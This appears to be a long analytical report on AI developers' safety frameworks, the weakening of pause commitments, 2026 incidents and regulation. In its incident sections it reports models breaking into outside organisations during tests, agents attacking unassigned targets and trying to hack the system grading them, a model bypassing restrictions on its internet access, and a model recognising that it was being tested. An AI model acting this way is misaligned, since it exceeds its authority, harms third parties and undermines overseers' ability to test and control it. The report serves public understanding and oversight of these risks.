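In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that the policy had led it to develop better screening software. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy, and some companies added similar screening for biological weapons.

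Testing was harder than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

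ASL-3 is good evidence that a company will take a precaution beyond the basic and obvious ones. However, it protects against people who misuse a model, and a model with aims of its own could still be dangerous. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for models that could carry out serious sabotage, which is closer to the danger of takeover, but the safeguard there is much less definite. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the April 2026 version, Anthropic commits to exploring and sharing more about its systems' capabilities, tendencies and overall risk, and about how it monitors them. That commitment could help outsiders notice a problem, but it doesn't specify what Anthropic must do about one.

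Company leaders also have a lot of discretion. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. Executives can reject its advice, although a committee of the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the body that makes the final decision. xAI's framework leaves room to release a model if its expected benefits outweigh the risks identified in testing.

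### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original policy also said that the safety levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outstripped Anthropic's ability to provide the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to pursue regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety plans, which it describes as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far.

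Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies and governments that a threshold mattered. Second, governments had acted slowly and had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

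Anthropic also gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change, in a statement that Firstpost reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Ambiguous tests can't fully explain the change. Anthropic had faced the same ambiguity with biological weapons and had responded by adding safeguards early, which was manageable. A pause would have been a much greater burden. If one company could not implement the safeguards required at a higher level by itself, the old policy might have obliged Anthropic to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued. A promise to pause would have made the most difference in that situation. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached those levels, so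 it never had to choose whether to keep the promise.

The new version does add some precautions. Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances. About once a year, another outside reviewer will check whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

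People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the earlier text warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that its commitments were firmer. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company.

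*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the commitments broken. Many of them now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. That expectation is close to a minimal-safety baseline, but ASL-3 shows that a company can do more than the baseline assumes without disrupting its business.

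If a company can rewrite its own policy, forecasters can rely on that policy to predict what the company will do only while the company still wants to follow it. For a forecaster, this matters more than whether Anthropic technically broke a promise.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI had made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals ten months earlier. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' releases already create. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI can do this only if:

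- the overall risk of severe harm does not increase
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developers', and it explains why it believes this

The argument for weakening safeguards when a rival lacks them is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing them. But each misaligned model adds a danger of its own, whatever other companies have released, so if OpenAI applied its conditions strictly, it could hardly ever use a rival's behavior to justify weaker safeguards against takeover. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the overall risk has increased.

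Anthropic's current policy has a similar provision. When deciding whether to go ahead, the company can consider how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the decision, along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

The evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta is thinner and comes mostly from the index's reviewers. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Under the April 2026 version, the company will release a model to the public "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". This condition could still prevent a release, but the company decides what counts as "acceptable". This version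 also covers more dangers than before, including misalignment and the company's internal use of its models. On the reasons for retreating, Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. The new one describes threats in more detail, includes loss of control among the catastrophic risks, and sets out plans to detect threatening behaviour and keep models easy to monitor. It lets Meta's Chief AI Officer or the director in charge of risk ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. The reviewers praised the framework's analysis of threats but said that Meta, too, had retreated from its pause commitments.

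All four companies have described the danger in more detail over time while weakening their promises to stop. The reviewers thought that making safeguards depend on competitors encourages a race to the bottom. This is plausible because, if each company can justify weaker safeguards by citing a less careful competitor, the least careful company has some influence over everyone's standards.

The companies' calls for a general pause are conditional in the same way. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, but none of the companies promised to go first. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals depend on several well-funded companies in different countries stopping at once, on identical terms that others could verify.

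A company that prefers to be careful if others are would make this kind of promise, but so would a company that doesn't want to stop and expects the conditions never to be met. We can't tell from the promise alone which kind of company made it. Working hard to bring about the conditions would be better evidence that a company is the first kind.

### The AI Safety Index

The index, now in its fourth edition, is the most systematic comparison of the companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies. Each expert graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

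| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

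A score of 4 is an A. Eight of these companies were also in the previous edition, from December 2025. Four of them received a lower overall grade this time, three received the same grade, and only Meta improved. The comparison is rough because the Institute added two indicators and a new reviewer.

The existential safety grades are the most relevant to takeover, but they make up only a sixth of the overall score. They cover a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company scored above a D+. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies. Those three scored better than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

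The reviewers, like Karnofsky, were judging companies against what they thought the danger required, so a D+ doesn't mean that a company makes only a minimal effort. The differences between companies are more useful for judging a minimal-safety baseline. The reviewers saw little sign that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral was engaging seriously with these risks, so the baseline may be about right for those companies. How much that matters depends on how close they are to building the most capable systems.

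The index relies mainly on public information and on the companies' own statements, which the Institute cannot verify, so a secretive company may get a worse grade than its precautions deserve. Four companies, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the Institute's survey, and all four are in the bottom half of the table. The evidence ends before the serious incidents of the following summer and the pauses that came after them.

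The Future of Life Institute, which published *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, isn't a neutral observer either. Its news page shows that it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. It chose the reviewers and the indicators, though it didn't set the grades. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and one reviewer runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Someone who thinks regulation would do more harm than good would have reason to grade the companies differently.

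The finding that companies have weakened their promises to pause is better supported than the grades. Anthropic confirmed its change, so in its case the finding doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment. Some reviewers made stronger claims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The written policies don't support a claim that strong, since OpenAI's conditions rule out adjustments that increase the overall risk. But companies interpret those conditions themselves, so Russell's claim may still turn out to describe what they do.

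### How companies kept earlier promises

The Seoul commitments followed promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on how closely their public conduct matched those promises. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety information, took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%.

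These scores are some evidence that voluntary promises are related to conduct. But the companies that scored highest may already have been doing much of what they promised, in which case the promises described their behaviour without changing it. To find out, a researcher would need to compare what each company did before and after it signed.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also found that much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as keeping a promise. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. A low score may therefore reflect a company's failure to disclose what it did, as well as a failure to act. The Seoul commitments were more specific because they called for each company to write down its thresholds in advance, which made later changes easier to see.

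### What a promise predicts

Most of the practices that have lasted are ones a company can carry out without delaying model releases. The leading developers still test their models for dangerous capabilities, publish the results in system cards or model cards, and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. OpenAI has regularly published reports on malicious uses of its models since February 2024. Laws in Europe and some American states now require companies to publish safety frameworks, which gives them another reason to keep publishing them.

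Even these practices have gaps where following them would cause delay. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of one model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If the main danger comes from systems automating research inside a company, a test finished before public release may still be too late. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and the reviewers found almost no independent auditing of safety tests.

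Companies have been much less reliable at keeping promises to give something up. The promises to pause are one example. Another is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, and began to seek defence work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had set up a lasting alternative.

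There are exceptions. Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and as a result lost a valuable contract that its rivals were free to take. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some of their most advanced work later in 2026, after weakening their promises to do so. A company that no longer promises to pause may still pause, especially right after an incident that reveals the danger.

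A forecaster can reasonably expect the leading companies to keep testing their models and publishing safety documents, since they have done both through several revisions of their policies. But a company's promise to pause development should raise the estimated chance of a pause only slightly if the company can revise the promise alone or use a rival's actions as an excuse to break it. What a company has already given up for safety is better evidence, particularly if it did so before an incident forced it to act.

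## The incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

Before any serious AI incident had happened, Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Schubert disagreed about how the public would react to one. In Hobbhahn's 2022 story, people forget each incident within days, but Schubert expected AI to alarm people more than an oil spill does. Schubert's view is plausible because an AI incident may preview what a more capable system could do, whereas one oil spill is a poor guide to the size of the next.

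Hobbhahn and Schubert's argument is about the public, but a minimal-safety baseline is an assumption about developers. A company might stop work after an incident that most people never hear about, or continue after a widely remembered one. The second half of 2026 provided evidence about both the public and developers.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July and September, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

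- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion about a week earlier.
- On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August, news came out that Meta's Muse model had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up.
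- On 18 September, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

On 28 September, the research organisation Transluce described attempts by AI agents to break into a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of agents it had previously traced to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

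Some of this evidence arrived late. Anthropic had to search old records to find its own breaches, and the public learned of Google's about four months after they happened. People can't respond to a warning sign that nobody has found or disclosed. Karnofsky had the same concern about a disaster that investigators fail to trace to an AI.

People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given its model access to the internet. If that is the whole explanation, the company can fix the test and carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) drew a more alarming conclusion about the Hugging Face attack. He described agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned them, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and it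 did little economic damage. But he worried that within 6–12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Both explanations could be right. The agents shouldn't have been able to reach outside systems, and they shouldn't have attacked those systems when they could. But a company that fixes only the access problem will see fewer incidents without changing what its models try to do.

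### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic responded with several pauses and delays. The table's second column shows what came before each measure, which is not always the reason the company gave.

| Measure | What came before it | Length | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack, and tests showing that its new model was very good at hacking | Two weeks; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release |
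| Anthropic pauses some training environments (announced 31 August) | Its disclosure of three breaches | Several weeks | Only the higher-risk environments; Anthropic also halted external hacking tests |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | A model bypassed safeguards to get access to the internet | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | Covered training, evaluation and the use of tools, but only for those models |
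| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Unauthorised behaviour, and concerns from its own researchers | No fixed end | Only this model |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model (announced 30 November) | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic kept releasing other models |
| Anthropic introduces a waiting period (announced 30 November) | Concern about AI systems building their successors | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier | Research on alignment, security and safety can continue |

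Axios reported OpenAI's two-week pause in August. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) writes that OpenAI held back its biggest training run to tighten security and run more safety tests on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra. She considered this expensive and admirable. But the testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because around half the time it recognised that they were testing it. OpenAI released it anyway, although Axios reported that only a small group would get its full hacking abilities.

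The safeguards that OpenAI added in August did not prevent another incident. Business Standard reported that in September one of OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press instead linked the pause that followed to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI stopped much more in this second pause than it had in August. In its essay of 30 November, it did not say how long the pause lasted or when work resumed.

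OpenAI gave up something more concrete when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which already existed and was better at completing tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which testers couldn't certify as safe, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had visibly exceeded its authority. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Cotra's concern that companies respond to misbehaviour they can see and do less about misbehaviour that a model might be concealing.

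These measures still went beyond Magma's usual response, which is to penalise the misbehaviour and retrain the model. OpenAI stopped training and withheld a product, and Anthropic stopped using some of its training environments. Whether this reduced the danger of takeover depends mostly on what the companies did during the pauses.

### A delay without an incident of its own

Companies that pause only after something goes wrong will act too late if the first failure is catastrophic. Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a model, seems to be an exception. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and that the delay was not a response to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

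Anthropic had already decided by October to delay pretraining a new model, so the rumours that made its announcement look suspicious can't explain that decision. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, the company disclosed that it had recently delayed the pretraining "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. The rumours, which spread over the weekend before the announcement, were that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed some of the claims as exaggerated or mistaken (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

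Incidents did influence the decision, though less directly. In September, Amodei said he had become convinced that the industry must slow down, both because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. So it is fair to describe the delay as a response to another company's incident and to similar but less severe ones at Anthropic.

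This is better than each developer waiting for a serious failure of its own. If developers learn from one another's failures, the whole industry gets more warning, as Barnett and Shah expected. But this still requires some developer to fail first, visibly and without doing irreversible harm.

Anthropic also held back a model well before the July disclosures. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A four-month delay before the summer's incidents is stronger evidence of foresight than a six-week delay after them. However, Amodei was defending his own company months later, and outsiders can't easily measure how much of its lead the company lost.

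In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claimed more generally that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

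### What outsiders could check

A company could announce a pause that doesn't delay its work. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training schedule, and Tech Trenches argues that outsiders won't see when pretraining begins either. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

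The prospectus is some evidence against this, because a company that makes a false statement to investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties. For that reason, even the sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that Anthropic moved something. A reader on LessWrong thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both points make an outright lie less likely. They are less reassuring if Anthropic really did move a date but could have used the same staff and computers almost as productively on something else.

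The 14-day waiting period is even harder to check. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. This is supposed to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. But Anthropic can still use the model for safety research, and some research could serve both purposes. A better way to read a model's internal computation, for example, might help researchers both detect deception and improve performance. Anthropic decides which category a project belongs to.

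Two weeks is also less than a quarter of the 60–90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, although he calls the shorter period an experiment.

His main answer to the verification problem is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally in September. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon promised to do the same.

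OpenAI's response is an example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and competitors feel pressure to copy it. He wrote that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

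But a practice can weaken as it spreads. Mowshowitz called embedded evaluators an excellent commitment, but reported that companies were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Limited access would be a serious problem for verifying a pause, because the information needed, such as training schedules and plans for future models, is also what companies keep from competitors.

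Outsiders learned something useful because Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The finding was unflattering to Anthropic, which was calling for a slowdown.

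On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of check, in which developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found this harder as its models have become more capable. But as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports, the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for violations. It also relies on a measure that OpenAI calculates with internal code, so outsiders can't verify its figures. Until someone fills these gaps, a threshold would be only slightly easier to check than a voluntary pause.

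### How much the pauses slowed things down

The companies kept releasing products while they were slowing down. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and updated Fable and Mythos on 9 November, while it was delaying pretraining.

The delay was still real. Pretraining happens long before a release, so delaying it in November affects products that customers might otherwise have bought in 2027. Anthropic was also withholding some newer models from general release until it had better software for detecting misuse. But the company could announce the pretraining delay without losing any current sales. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds also had to buy them.

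A six-week delay is much too short to cancel out the recent acceleration, as METR's estimate helps to show. Suppose that Anthropic is progressing at twice last year's rate and that the delay stops all progress for six weeks, which exaggerates its effect. In the other 46 weeks, the company would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at last year's rate. The delay could still be useful if the company spends the time on something that would otherwise have come too late.

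Anthropic said it would use the time to improve security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, described several projects:

- setting up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models
- finding and fixing security problems in internal systems, of which it had already fixed more than 18,000
- replacing software from other companies with its own versions
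- improving the data and environments that it uses to train models
- assessing whether a major new training method would make models less safe or harder to monitor before adopting it

The first three projects mainly protect models from theft. They might also make it harder for a model to copy itself to computers outside the company, but they don't change the model's aims. Better training environments could change those aims, and checking new methods in advance could prevent Anthropic from building a model that people can't monitor. These two projects are more relevant to the danger of a model that has learned to pass its tests, although their value depends on how strictly the company applies them.

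The staffing changes may matter more than the delay because they could last longer. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, most of them from teams that train and run its models. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Moving people who could otherwise have made the next model more capable is a real sacrifice for a company competing with other developers.

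Amodei does not want a longer halt at present. He thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states might build it first, and he believes people can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei did not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out that it couldn't. The objection matters because a model that conceals its aims might never provide the evidence that would lead Anthropic to stop.

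A commenter on StanislavKrym's post used rough numbers to explain why a worried developer might still keep building AI. Suppose it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it gets there first, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance from 80% to 60%. It can justify delays that raise the 80% figure, provided it keeps the lead. A developer that reasons this way will take short pauses and avoid long ones, even if it sincerely believes there is a 20% risk of disaster. Its competitors may reason the same way about themselves, but they can't all be right that AI is safest in their hands.

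Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension would be much better evidence of safety effort than the original announcement, because Anthropic would be choosing its safety standard over a date it had already given to investors and competitors.

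### Whether people forgot

People still remembered the incidents months later. In November, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, journalists still cited it to explain why Anthropic was slowing down. In September, Alberto had written that concerns about AI safety had gone mainstream because Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic over safety. He added that the hacks had made the problems real.

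On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Anthropic was therefore under pressure from people who had once been among its closest allies.

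Schubert's prediction was more accurate than Hobbhahn's, at least for journalists and people who follow AI. But the summer was an easy test. Four companies disclosed breaches within about two months, so people hardly had time to forget one incident before they heard about the next. We don't know whether the attack on Hugging Face would have held people's attention if it had been the only incident.

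There is less evidence about everyone else. Rodriguez reported that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, thought AI was moving too fast, but she did not name the poll. A single figure also can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, which would require asking comparable groups the same question before and after July. And people can think AI is moving too fast without caring enough to change how they vote or what they buy.

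The people who were paying attention also disagreed about what should happen next. According to Alberto, some called Amodei's first essay a marketing ploy ahead of the stock market listing, and others called it far too weak. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

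## What governments have required

Trump's rejection of a slowdown doesn't settle what governments will require, because Congress, the American states and other countries also make rules. But officials can pay a lot of attention to AI without obliging anyone to be more careful. Government responses fall into four groups:

- Attention: officials hold hearings, propose bills or open talks, but developers don't have to change anything.
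- Voluntary agreement: companies promise something, and no law punishes them for breaking the promise.
- Binding duty: a law or order obliges developers in general to do something.
- Enforcement: officials use legal powers against particular companies, from formal questions to a fine or a ban.

| Measure | Group | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Binding duty | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
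| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Binding duty | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Enforcement, at the earliest stage | No fine or formal investigation |
| California's SB 53 | Binding duty | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding duty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic | Enforcement | Issued in June 2026 |
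| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies | Enforcement, at the earliest stage | Confirmed by an official in September 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement | Six companies signed it in September 2026 |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Attention | Announced in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Attention, unless Congress passes it | A bill that one of its sponsors is rewriting |

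Barnett forecast that governments would impose binding duties, but apart from Biden's executive order, the evidence he gave in 2023 showed only that they were paying attention to AI, for example by holding a summit and a congressional hearing.

### The order that Barnett cited

An executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents power over industry, to make companies report to the government if they trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human control through deception. But the order did not let the government stop a model that did badly in the tests.

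Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. He did not need Congress, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders. Barnett was right that the government had started to take the danger seriously, but the order was weak evidence that it would continue.

Trump later issued his own AI order. In June 2026, Amodei urged him to go further and require tests for several dangers, including loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

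### What the laws oblige a developer to do

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover frontier developers, but rely more on disclosure.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
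|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers that exceed 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers as in California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents |
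| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The European law requires developers to reduce the risks they find, while SB 53 mainly requires them to explain how they will do so and then follow that plan. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 53, a company that has promised to pause therefore takes less risk by removing the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, than by breaking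 it.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped that ban and followed California's approach more closely.

The penalties also differ greatly. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million in Europe but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is less than half an hour of its sales. The American laws may still influence companies by exposing them to bad publicity or providing evidence for lawsuits against them.

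Europe has delayed some of its other rules. *The National Law Review* reported that a law in force since July 2026 postponed duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The law did not postpone the duties for frontier models. It also banned AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the ban began to apply on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The maximum percentage fine for such a system is therefore more than twice the maximum for a frontier developer that fails to manage a systemic risk. The difference may partly be because legislators find it easier to agree on a harm they can already see.

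### The first attempts at enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate frontier models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

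The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But she still didn't know how many there had been or how many had occurred in Europe. The Commission had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This limits the reporting duty, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

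Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic might begin in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The European Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers, so it had not fined either company over the break-ins.

It is also unclear whether the law covers models that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules won't apply during testing unless a model escapes its test and affects the European market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. On this reading, the duty begins only after the escape that a precaution should have prevented. Bloomberg's sources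 suggested a broader reading, in which the break-ins could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The difference matters a lot if the main danger of takeover comes from unreleased systems.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law, so it might punish a company for misleading the public about safety, but it has no general power to license AI models.

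The Commerce Department took the most forceful American action. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. The order shows that a government can restrict a frontier model quickly when it already has the legal power and wants to use it. But restricting who may use a model doesn't make it safer for the people who still have access, and the order wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from using the models in its own research.

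### Promises and talks

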